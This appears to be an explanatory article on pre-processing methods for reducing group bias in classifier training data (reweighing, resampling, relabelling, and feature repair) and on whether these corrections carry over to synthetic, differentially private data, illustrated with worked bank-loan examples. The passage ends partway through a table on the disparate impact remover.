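# Correcting Bias in Training Data Before a Classifier Learns, and Whether the Correction Works on Synthetic Data

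## What is being corrected and how the result is measured

Pre-processing fairness algorithms change a training dataset so that a classifier trained on it treats groups of people more equally. Some reweight the records or edit their labels and features. Others build a synthetic dataset that removes a chosen source of bias. Researchers have mostly applied these methods to records of real people. Banks, hospitals and universities now have reasons to train on synthetic records instead. A correction that works on real data may not work on a synthetic version of it.

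Experiments on this point have produced different results. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, report that standard corrections improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found that corrections removed only some of the unfairness in models trained on privacy-protected synthetic data, and that those that act on the training data reduced accuracy. The two teams measured different things, which may explain some of the difference.

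### How a classifier picks up a group difference

Suppose a bank has a table of past loan applications. Each row is an applicant, and the columns hold income, postcode, occupation, years in the current job, sex, and whether a loan officer approved the loan. The bank trains a classifier, a program that learns from these rows to predict the last column (the label) for new applicants. Sex is the protected attribute, the column that records the group a person belongs to.

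Suppose the officers turned down some women whom they would have approved as men. The table records those refusals as correct answers, so a classifier that reproduces them scores well. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes this as an algorithm inheriting the prejudices of earlier decision makers through imperfect data. A gap in the label can also have another origin, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two in a lending example. Under historical bias, the label is accurate and the disparity comes from structural discrimination. For example, women may earn less and really have more trouble repaying. Under measurement bias, the recorded label misstates the truth for one group. A classifier trained on that label looks well calibrated because its predicted probabilities match the recorded frequencies, but its predictions for the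 affected group get further from the truth as the misstatement grows. The bank cannot tell from the table alone which kind of bias it has.

Deleting the sex column is a poor remedy for bias because other columns are proxies that carry information about the protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns that people from one postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing its residents harms people of that origin, even though the training data have no column for racial origin. Occupation could be a proxy for sex in the same way. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deleting the column "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for this reason.

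Leaving the column out can even create an error. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US platform whose underwriting excludes race and sex. The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, and the researchers traced the difference partly to risk estimates that were too high for women. Adding sex to the model would remove the error but break US fair-lending law. Correcting the risk estimates also wouldn't help every disadvantaged group, because the model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and an accurate one would presumably offer them worse terms.

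Group size also affects what a classifier learns. If the table holds 9,000 men and 1,000 women, patterns among men dominate the fit. The essay *How big data is unfair* argues that models of minorities are generally worse because there is proportionately less data about them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit files of 50 million US consumers and found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. If group size were the cause, training a separate model for each group, or giving smaller groups more influence in a shared model, should narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson tried both, and the gap barely changed. About half of it came from the composition of the credit files, such as how few loans or years of history they covered. Reweighting records may not fix such a gap, because it changes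 how much a group counts but cannot supply information that the columns lack.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the bank sets aside 200 applications, half from men and half from women, and compares the classifier's predictions with the recorded decisions.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the record | 60 | 40 |
| of these, classifier approves | 48 | 28 |
| Refused in the record | 40 | 60 |
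| of these, classifier approves | 12 | 12 |
| All approvals by the classifier | 60 | 40 |

The demographic parity gap, or statistical parity difference, is the difference between groups in how often the classifier gives the positive prediction. Here it is 60/100 − 40/100 = 0.20. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the classifier finds, which here is 48/60 − 28/40 = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The error-rate gap is the difference in how often the classifier is wrong. The classifier misclassifies 24 of the 100 men (12 missed approvals and 12 unwarranted ones) and 24 of the 100 women, so this gap is zero.

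Now the bank lowers the cutoff for women until the classifier approves 60 of them: 38 of the 40 whom the officers approved, and 22 of the 60 whom they refused. The demographic parity gap falls to zero. The equal opportunity gap becomes 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, which is larger in magnitude than before and favours women. The classifier still makes 24 mistakes about each sex, so the third measure does not change.

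Hardt and colleagues found the same conflict in 301,536 real US credit scores from 2003. With race as the protected attribute, they computed the cutoffs that a profit-maximising lender would choose under various fairness rules. With a single cutoff for everyone, Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. Cutoffs set for demographic parity reversed this disparity, but the lender kept 69.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity and 99.3% under the single cutoff.

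Hardt and colleagues also object to demographic parity on principle. A classifier that reproduced the label perfectly in the table above would approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so it would fail on parity with a gap of 0.20 even though its equal opportunity gap would be zero. The strength of this objection depends on what the label records. In the credit-score data, the label records an event, default. In the bank's table, it records an officer's decision. Women whom the officers wrongly refused are therefore not counted as positive cases, and a classifier that copied a prejudiced officer perfectly would show no equal opportunity gap. Because demographic parity ignores the label, it is a crude measure when the groups really differ but a useful one when the labels may be biased.

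All these gaps depend on a cutoff. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the minimum score for a loan. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the classifier approves) against the false positive rate (the share of negative cases that it approves) as that cutoff moves. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

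Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, turned this curve into a fairness measure, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA. Draw one curve for each group and take the area between them:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |m(x) − w(x)| dx

where m(x) and w(x) are the true positive rates for men and women at false positive rate x. Zero means that the curves coincide. The absolute value matters when the curves cross. If the men's curve lies on average 0.06 above the women's over the left half of the plot and 0.06 below it over the right half, the two AUCs are equal and a simple subtraction gives zero, while ABROCA is 0.06.

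ABROCA does not depend on the approval cutoff. When the bank lowered the cutoff for women, nobody's score changed, so both curves and ABROCA stayed the same. A classifier can rank applicants equally well within each sex and still approve far fewer women. Liu and colleagues report ABROCA, the error-rate gap and the equal opportunity gap, but not demographic parity. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report the demographic parity, equal opportunity and accuracy gaps, where the accuracy gap is the error-rate gap with its sign flipped. A correction aimed at demographic parity could therefore look strong in one study and weak in the other, even if it had the same effect in both.

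Small test sets inflate ABROCA too, since chance can only push the two curves apart. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a classifier that was equally good for two groups, with an AUC of 0.8 for both. The median ABROCA was still 0.08 with 100 test records, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, handles this with a permutation test that shuffles the group labels 200 times and checks how often the shuffled data give an ABROCA as large as the observed one.

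None of these measures means much without a measure of predictive power. A bank that approves everyone, for example, has demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps of zero. Gardner and colleagues point out that adding randomness to the predictions can also bring ABROCA to zero, but worsens performance. In their comparison of models that predicted dropout in 44 online courses, the model with the lowest average ABROCA (0.018) had an AUC of 0.558, not much better than guessing. A fairer model did not always predict worse, since a classification tree had both a lower ABROCA than a neural network (0.028 versus 0.035) and a higher AUC (0.715 versus 0.653).

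### Where a correction can act

Pre-processing changes the training data before anyone trains a classifier. Reweighing, for example, weights the records so that sex and approval become statistically independent. In-processing changes the training itself, typically by adding a penalty so that the algorithm minimises prediction error + λ × unfairness, where λ sets how much fairness counts. Post-processing adjusts the classifier's predictions without changing the classifier, as the bank did when it gave women a lower cutoff.

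Correcting the data is attractive because the correction stays with the table wherever it is used. A bank that publishes a corrected table, or passes it to three departments, does not have to rely on each user to train with a fair algorithm or adjust cutoffs afterwards. Liu and colleagues confined their experiments to pre-processing for a similar reason, since they could correct each dataset and then feed it to any downstream classifier. The correction is not guaranteed to work with every classifier, though. Reweighing, for example, has no effect on a learner that ignores weights.

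In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone notes a paradox in anti-discrimination law. A decision maker must ignore the protected attribute to avoid treating people differently, but must consider it to avoid unequal effects. Cofone proposes resolving this by modifying the training data with existing pre-processing techniques.

### Why anyone trains on artificial records

Loan files are sensitive, and data-protection law limits what a bank may share. The hoped-for solution, described in *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025), is to fit a model, called a generator, to the real table and share its output, a synthetic table of artificial rows that resemble the real ones. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, set up an expert group on synthetic data in March 2023. The web page for its *Generating and using synthetic data for models in financial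 services* presents synthetic data as a way to experiment and develop models while protecting privacy. *Machine Learning for Synthetic Data Generation* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies can get synthetic records faster, without the clearance that real ones need, and that these records are attractive in education because of ethical limits on using real student records.

Generators come in several kinds. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. One turns random noise into rows, and the other classifies rows as real or artificial. Training pushes the first to produce rows that the second misclassifies. CTGAN is a common GAN for tables, and DECAF is a GAN that can remove chosen causal links as it generates rows. A diffusion model adds noise to real rows step by step, learns to reverse the steps, and then generates new rows by running the reversal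 from pure noise. Language models can also generate rows. The GReaT method writes each real row as text, fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the text, and samples new rows from the model.

Marginals-based generators are easier to inspect. A marginal is a set of counts for a few columns, such as how many rows combine "female" with "approved". PrivBayes, MST and AIM each choose which marginals to measure, then sample rows that match them. MST links the columns in a tree, favouring pairs that are most informative about each other. In each round, AIM measures the marginal expected to improve accuracy most. The choice of marginals affects fairness because columns with no direct link in such a model are independent once the columns between them are fixed. A generator that never measures sex together with approval can therefore reproduce the approval gap only to the extent that other columns,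 such as occupation, account for it.

Artificial rows are not private just because they are artificial, since a generator can reproduce a real applicant almost exactly. Differential privacy is the standard protection, and NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US standards agency, treats it as a way to quantify the risk a person runs by appearing in a dataset. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as fitting a generator and sampling a table from it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

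Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one applicant's record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.05 the factor is about 1.05, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it exceeds 22,000, which is not much of a promise on paper. Generators meet the condition by adding random noise to their counts or training steps, and a smaller budget requires more noise. (Many published generators satisfy a slightly relaxed version that allows a small extra probability of failure.)

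The privacy guarantee still holds whatever a bank later does to the synthetic table, as long as the bank doesn't go back to the real one. Correcting a private synthetic table for fairness therefore causes no further loss of privacy. Privacy researchers call this property post-processing, which here does not mean adjusting a classifier's predictions.

Under this noise, simpler generators have usually done better. Cormode and colleagues review a benchmark of 12 private generators on seven datasets, in which most of the GANs failed to reproduce even the frequencies of values in single columns, while marginals-based methods performed well. In another experiment they review, a private version of CTGAN did not improve as the privacy budget ε increased, and PATE-GAN, a GAN designed for differential privacy, improved only once ε exceeded about 3. At the time of their survey, nobody had systematically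 compared diffusion and language-model generators with marginals-based ones under differential privacy.

### Four pipelines and one comparison

To test whether a correction still works on synthetic data, the bank trains four classifiers: one on the real table, one on the corrected real table, one on the synthetic table, and one on the corrected synthetic table. It tests all four on the same real applicants, whose records it kept out of training for both the generator and the classifiers. A synthetic test set would share the generator's mistakes with the synthetic training table, so it could show a gap closing even if the gap remains for real people.

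Angelozzi and Arcolezi build their benchmark on these four pipelines. They use 60% of the real records for training and fit the generator only to those records. They use another 20% to tune post-processing methods, test on the remaining 20%, and repeat everything with 20 random seeds. For their main results, Liu and colleagues also test on real records, using 30% of the real table after training on 70% of each real or synthetic table.

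A correction transfers if applying it to the synthetic training table narrows the gap on real people about as much as applying it to the real table does. Some invented demographic parity gaps, all measured on the same real applicants, illustrate possible results.

| Trained on | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real table | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Real table, corrected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
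| Synthetic table | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic table, corrected | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

In case 1 the correction reduces the gap by 0.15 on the real table and 0.14 on the synthetic one, so it transfers. In case 2 it reduces the synthetic pipeline's gap by only 0.03, and most of the gap remains. The reduction in case 3 is also 0.03, but the final gap is as small as the one from the corrected real table because the generator had already weakened the link between sex and approval. This may benefit the applicants, or the generator may have weakened every relationship in the data, including those involving income and repayment history, in which case the AUC of the synthetic pipeline will also have dropped.

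The size of the improvement can also mislead in the other direction. If a generator doubles the gap from 0.20 to 0.40 and the correction then halves it, the reduction is 0.20, which is larger than the 0.15 achieved on the real table. But women who apply for loans would still face a gap of 0.20, four times the 0.05 that remains after correcting the real table.

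## Reweighting and relabelling the training records

The mildest corrections leave every feature unchanged and alter only the records' weights in training or their labels. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three such methods: reweighing, resampling, and a form of relabelling that they call massaging. Each method removes the demographic parity gap from the labels in the training table but keeps the overall share of positive labels the same, since a bank, for example, can make only a limited number of loans. Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a classifier trained on a table without a gap would probably have a smaller gap in its predictions. Their baseline was to drop the protected attribute and the columns most correlated with it.

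### Reweighing

Suppose the bank's training table holds 1,000 applicants. The officers approved 300 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women, so the approval rates are 50% and 25%, and 40% overall. Had they approved both sexes at the overall rate, the table would show 240 approved men and 160 approved women. Reweighing gives each record a weight equal to the expected size of its cell divided by the actual size:

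w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here P(a) is the share of records in group a, P(y) is the share with label y, and P(a, y) is the share with both. For approved women the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6.

| | Records | Expected if independent | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 300 | 240 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Men refused | 300 | 360 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Women approved | 100 | 160 | 1.6 | 160 |
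| Women refused | 300 | 240 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted approval rate is 240/600 = 40% for men and 160/400 = 40% for women. Reweighting equalizes the rates in any table where all four cells contain records. The weighted share of a cell is P(a, y) × w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y), so group and label are statistically independent in the weighted data. Adding the shares for the two labels within a group gives P(a), so each group keeps its original total weight. The weighted approval rate in group a is therefore P(a) × P(approved) / P(a) = P(approved), which is the same for both groups.

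Reweighing moves weight from refused women to approved women, and from approved men to refused men. Each group's total weight stays the same, so women as a group do not gain influence. A bank that is worried about having too few women in its data needs different weights.

During training, the learner multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the record's weight. Wrongly refusing an approved woman costs 1.6, twice as much as wrongly refusing an approved man. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out what this does to a logistic regression that has the protected attribute among its inputs. The predicted log-odds for everyone in group a shift by

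logit P(approved) − logit P(approved | a)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). In the bank's table the shift is +0.69 for women, which doubles their odds of approval, and −0.41 for men, which cuts theirs by a third. A woman with an estimated 40% chance of approval moves up to 57%, and a man with 55% moves down to 45%. At a cutoff of 50%, both decisions change. The formula is exact only in large samples, for an unpenalised model of the right form, but it shows that reweighing acts much like a separate cutoff for each sex.

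That comparison may raise a legal concern. Kamiran and Calders wanted classifiers that use the protected attribute in training but not when making predictions, partly because someone may be legally accountable for the decisions. Without the sex column, the model cannot apply a separate shift to each sex, so the correction has to work through the other columns.

### Resampling and massaging

For learners that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the records in proportion to their weights. In uniform sampling, the bank draws 240 records at random, with replacement, from the 300 approved men and 160 from the 100 approved women, then samples the other two cells the same way. The new table again has 1,000 rows and a 40% approval rate for each sex.

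Preferential sampling chooses the records more carefully by using a ranker, a model that scores applicants by their probability of approval. After training the ranker, the bank deletes the 60 approved men with the lowest scores and the 60 refused women with the highest scores. It then duplicates the 60 approved women with the lowest scores and the 60 refused men with the highest scores. All of these applicants are close to the decision boundary, where Kamiran and Calders expect discrimination to have changed the most decisions.

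Massaging uses the same kind of ranker but changes labels. The bank relabels the highest-scoring refused women as approved, and the same number of the lowest-scoring approved men as refused. Each such pair raises the women's approval rate by 1/400 and lowers the men's by 1/600. Closing a gap of 0.25 therefore takes

M = 0.25 × (400 × 600) / 1,000 = 60 pairs

After these 120 changes, 160 of 400 women and 240 of 600 men have a positive label, which is again 40% for each. When M is not a whole number, the method rounds it up, which matters only in tiny tables. The online chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* has a ten-row example with M = 1.4. Relabelling two pairs changes the approval rate from 5/6 to 3/6 for citizens and from 1/4 to 3/4 for noncitizens, so noncitizens now have the higher rate.

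The ranker is trained on the same officers' decisions that the bank distrusts, so massaging can equalise the totals without identifying the applicants those officers treated unfairly. If the officers marked down all women equally, the order among women is still sound. But if they were hardest on women with career breaks, the ranker will score those women low, and massaging will promote other women instead.

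Kamiran and Calders also proved that if a classifier reproduces the recorded labels perfectly, closing its gap while keeping the number of approvals fixed lowers its accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × (size of the gap). For the bank, that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.12, or 120 applicants in 1,000, the same number that massaging relabels. Accuracy here means agreement with the officers' decisions, so if the officers were prejudiced, some of those 120 "errors" are improvements.

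### What equal rates in the training table do not guarantee

A classifier trained on data with equal rates can still produce unequal rates in its predictions. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, applied reweighing to three standard datasets. Reweighing reduced the gap in the training labels to zero in all three, from 0.195 on Adult (US census records, used to predict income above $50,000), 0.135 on COMPAS (criminal defendants and reoffending), and 0.075 on German Credit. A logistic regression trained on the reweighed Adult data had a smaller gap in its predictions at most cutoffs than one trained on the original data, with similar accuracy, but the gap did not disappear.

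Proxies are one reason. Suppose the bank's classifier receives only an applicant's job type, technical or clerical, and the officers made the following decisions.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Technical job | 240 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| Clerical job | 60 of 200 | 60 of 300 |

These are the same 1,000 applicants, so the weights calculated above still apply. Reweighing changes the approval rate from 56% to 52% for technical jobs and from 24% to 29% for clerical jobs. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier approves everyone with a technical job and nobody else, both before and after reweighing. It approves 67% of the men and 25% of the women, a gap of 42 points, although the weighted labels have no gap. Reweighing reduces the difference between the average scores for men and women from 13 points to 10, but it changes no decisions. The weights depend only on sex and label,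 so they don't change the link between sex and occupation among approved applicants or among refused ones.

Reweighing also aims at demographic parity, not equal error rates, although people often use it for the latter. Ionescu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with accurate labels, repeating each condition 3,000 times. Reweighing roughly halved the demographic parity gap, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. It harmed the group with more true positive cases, most heavily when that group was small. When the group made up 20% of the records, the share of its positive cases that a logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from this group doing worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who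 looked only at accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement with no drawback. With a decision tree, reweighing turned a 0.3-point gap in missed cases into a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction.

The shift affects small groups more because it pulls each group towards the overall rate, which depends mostly on the larger group. Whether the shift does harm depends on the labels. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them correctly, reweighing causes missed diagnoses. If doctors screen the group less often and so record too few cases, reweighing may partly correct for the undercount.

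A bank that trusts its labels and wants equal error rates can use other weights. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) targets equalized odds, which requires the same true positive and false positive rates in every group. Scikit-fair's *Preprocessing* page gives the method's weight as the size of the group divided by the size of the cell. The bank's weights would be 2 for all men, 4 for approved women and 1.33 for refused women, so that approvals and refusals count equally within each sex. *FairBalance* reports that this weighting improved equalized odds on eight real datasets with little loss of predictive performance. For the bank, however, the weighted approval rate would rise from 40% to 50%, which pushes the classifier to grant more loans in total.

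Rare cells cause a more practical problem. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 applicants are women and the officers approved two of them, with the overall approval rate still at 40%. The expected number is 16, so each of the two women gets a weight of 8, and anything peculiar to their files counts eight times. One fewer approval would raise the weight to about 16, and one more would lower it to about 5.3. If no women were approved, the formula would divide by zero. Combining protected attributes makes rare cells more common. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, note that k two-valued attributes and a two-valued label need 2^(k+1) weights, so sex, race and age group together need 16.

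### Results on real data

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on three datasets: 48,842 US census records, now usually called Adult; 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census; and 1,994 US communities with their crime rates. They corrected only the training data and tested on unaltered records. On the US census data, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 3.3 and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a person by the seven most similar training records, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, though reweighing kept accuracy high.

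The corrections had more effect on unstable learners such as decision trees, whose output changes a lot when a few records change. Kamiran and Calders tested this for massaging by varying the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier. With more neighbours, the classifier became more stable and more accurate, but more of the gap remained.

Later tests also found that reweighing reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?*, Badran, Côté and colleagues (2022) used the COMPAS dataset to measure the ratio between the two sexes' rates of positive predictions, where 1 means equality. For a logistic regression, reweighing raised this ratio from 0.69 to 0.86 and lowered the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, only from 0.701 to 0.697.

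The most useful recent comparison is by Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, who ran reweighting, uniform resampling and preferential resampling on five credit and income datasets with three kinds of classifier. They divide the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions by the other group's and accept any ratio from 0.80 to 1.25. They do the same for true positive rates, which gives a ratio version of equal opportunity. Of the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, this many fell within the accepted range:

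| | Positive predictions | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 12 |
| Reweighting | 8 | 12 |
| Uniform resampling | 8 | 14 |
| Preferential resampling | 14 | 11 |

Reweighting usually moved the ratio of positive predictions between groups towards parity, but often not far enough, and with a random forest on Taiwanese credit data it made the ratio slightly worse (0.69 to 0.67). Preferential resampling nearly always reached parity but sometimes made equal opportunity worse. On Adult with logistic regression, it raised the ratio of women's to men's positive predictions from 0.32 to 1.12, but the classifier then correctly identified high-earning women 1.77 times as often as high-earning men. With reweighting, the first ratio reached only 0.63, while the second was already above parity at 1.31. Adult's labels record income rather than an officer's opinion, so this overshoot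 is hard to defend as a correction of biased labels. The comparison leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't show how preferential resampling affected it.

Saini and colleagues found less support for reweighing. They used a random forest on 11 real datasets and compared three sets of weights: equal weights, the Kamiran and Calders weights, and weights that a genetic algorithm found by trial and error. For each set, they trained 1,000 models per data split and measured how good a range of trade-offs between performance and fairness the models offered. The Kamiran and Calders weights did not do significantly better than equal weights. The genetic algorithm's weights beat both on 10 of the 11 datasets when the aims were accuracy and demographic parity.

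This result is consistent with the studies in which reweighing narrowed the gap. Saini and colleagues built each range from the best of 1,000 models as scored on the test set, so with equal weights there were 1,000 chances to get a fair model by luck. A bank that trains one model has only one chance. Their result suggests that the formula's weights are a reasonable default but not the best available, at least for someone who can train a model hundreds of times.

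### Choosing between weights, resampling and relabelling

Weights are the natural first choice when the learner accepts them. They discard no records, involve no random draw and leave every value as the bank recorded it. Guidance for IBM's fairness toolkit, quoted in the notes *AI Fairness 360*, recommends reweighing for applications that do not allow changes to the values. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found reweighing the most stable of the pre-processing methods they tried on synthetic tables with differential privacy.

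Resampling suits learners that cannot use weights, including some recent ones such as tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from example records without further training. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) balanced its groups by subsampling because the models of the time could not handle weights. Resampling also suits a recipient who would overlook a column of weights. Its drawback is that it deletes some records and duplicates others. The bank should split its data before resampling, because otherwise copies of one applicant can end up in both the training and the test set and make the classifier look better than it is. If parity is the goal and reweighing leaves too much of the gap, preferential resampling is the stronger option, as long as someone checks the true positive rates afterwards.

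Massaging is the hardest method to justify outside an experiment, though researchers still use it for comparison, as in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025). Kamiran and Calders themselves call it "rather intrusive". The bank's massaged table would show 60 women with loans they never received and 60 men without loans they did receive. Neither an auditor nor a court could use it to find out what the officers had done. The new labels are at least arguably closer to what the officers should have decided, but if the labels recorded whether borrowers defaulted, changing them would make the record false. A bank that relabels anyway should keep the original labels in a separate column and tell every recipient which ones it changed.

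## Changing or removing the features that reveal the group

Reweighing does not change the columns, so a classifier can still infer an applicant's sex from occupation. Four other methods change the columns, from deleting one column to replacing them all.

### Suppression

Suppression deletes the protected column and keeps everything else. If the bank's 1,000 applicants from the earlier example have only two features, sex and job type, a classifier with both columns can learn a separate approval rate for each combination: 60% for men in technical jobs, 40% for women in technical jobs, 30% for men in clerical jobs and 20% for women in clerical jobs. With a cutoff of 50%, it approves only the men in technical jobs, who make up 67% of all men, and no women.

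Without the sex column, the classifier approves everyone with a technical job, as in the earlier job-type example, and the gap narrows from 67 points to 42. Suppression stops the classifier from treating a man and a woman with the same job differently, but the classifier still favours the job that more men have. This may be why the evidence on suppression is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which it improved fairness, and others that criticise it because proxies for the group remain in the data.

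Courts have also dealt with proxies. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests and high school diplomas in hiring, both of which correlated with race. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, conclude from this case that using a proxy with the same effect as race is no better than using race itself. To test whether a table still contains such proxies, they propose training a model to predict the protected attribute from the other columns and measuring its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates for the two groups. In the bank's table, guessing "man" for technical jobs and "woman" for clerical ones is wrong for 200 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. The balanced error rate is (0.33 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.29, while coin-flipping would give 0.5.

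Feldman and colleagues connect this number to the 80% rule, a US guideline under which a selection process has a disparate impact if one group's selection rate is 80% of the other's or less. Suppose a classifier breaks the rule and approves a share β of the women. It must then approve at least 1.25β of the men. Anyone can turn this classifier into a predictor of sex by guessing "man" for each approval and "woman" for each refusal. The balanced error rate of that predictor is at most

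(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

So if no model can predict sex this well from the remaining columns, no classifier that uses only those columns and approves a share β of women can break the 80% rule. For the bank, β is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.47, so job type, at 0.29, clearly fails the test. It is harder to show that the columns pass, because the bank can't try every model and a better one might still predict sex well enough to fail them.

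The bank could delete job type too, as Kamiran and Calders did with the most correlated columns in their baseline. But job type may help predict an applicant's ability to repay, and deleting it removes that information along with the information about sex. The other three methods are meant to keep the useful information in a proxy.

### The correlation remover

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fairness, has a tool called the correlation remover. For each feature it runs a linear regression on the protected attribute and subtracts the part that the regression predicts. Let z be the feature, s the protected attribute coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, and s̄ the average of s. The regression finds the number w that minimises the sum of (z − w(s − s̄))² over all records, and the corrected feature is

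z* = z − w(s − s̄)

The user can apply the correction partially through a strength setting α between 0 and 1:

z′ = αz* + (1 − α)z

At α = 1 the correlation with the protected attribute is zero, and at α = 0 nothing changes. The tool then drops the protected column.

With only two groups, w is the difference between their averages. If men earn 50,000 on average and women earn 40,000, then w = −10,000. If 40% of the applicants are women, the tool adds 6,000 to every woman's income and subtracts 4,000 from every man's, so both averages become 46,000. At α = 0.5, the shifts are half as large and a difference of 5,000 remains.

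Every applicant keeps the same position within their own group, and the labels don't change. Among all linear corrections that remove the correlation, this one changes the features least, measured by squared error. But it equalises only the averages. Suppose three men earn 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 and three women earn 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Both averages are 50,000, so w is zero and the tool changes nothing, yet a bank that requires an income of 70,000 would approve one man and no women.

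The problem is more obvious with yes/no features. If we code a technical job as 1 and a clerical job as 0, the averages are 0.67 for men and 0.25 for women, so the tool adds 0.25 to every woman's value and subtracts 0.17 from every man's. The last column below gives the approval score from a linear regression trained on the corrected feature.

| | Recorded approval rate | Original value | Corrected value | Score |
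|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, technical | 40% | 1 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| Men, technical | 60% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Women, clerical | 20% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Men, clerical | 30% | 0 | −0.17 | 0.22 |

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. The average score here is 0.40 for each sex, as intended, but with a cutoff of 0.50 the bank approves the technical women, who are a quarter of all women, and no men.

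A decision tree does worse because each of the four corrected values belongs to one sex and one job type, so the tree can learn the recorded approval rate for each combination. It approves only the technical men, as it would if the bank had kept the sex column, and the gap is 67 points, compared with 42 under plain suppression. Fairlearn's documentation notes that zero correlation does not imply independence, and recommends the tool mainly for linear models and similar models, such as logistic regression. With trees or boosted trees, a bank should check whether the corrected columns still predict sex before relying on them.

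The regression can also handle several protected attributes at once, but it adds up their separate effects. If older women's income is lower than the separate effects of age and sex would predict, their average income will still be too low after the correction. The bank can avoid this by giving each combination of age group and sex its own column.

### The disparate impact remover

Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover gives each numeric feature the same distribution in every group, not just the same average. It preserves each person's rank within their own group and leaves the labels unchanged.

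Let F_a(z) be the rank of value z within group a, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let F_a⁻¹(u) be the value at rank u in that group. The target value at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank:

Q(u) = median over groups a of F_a⁻¹(u)

A person in group a with value z gets the value that the target distribution has at the same rank:

z* = Q(F_a(z))

The repair level λ sets how far each value moves, with 0 for no repair and 1 for a full one:

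z′ = (1 − λ)z + λz*

With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values. Here is the method applied to the incomes, in thousands, of five men and five women.

| Rank within group | Men | Women | Both, λ = 1 | Men, λ = 0.5 | Women, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Middle | 50 | 40 | 45 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
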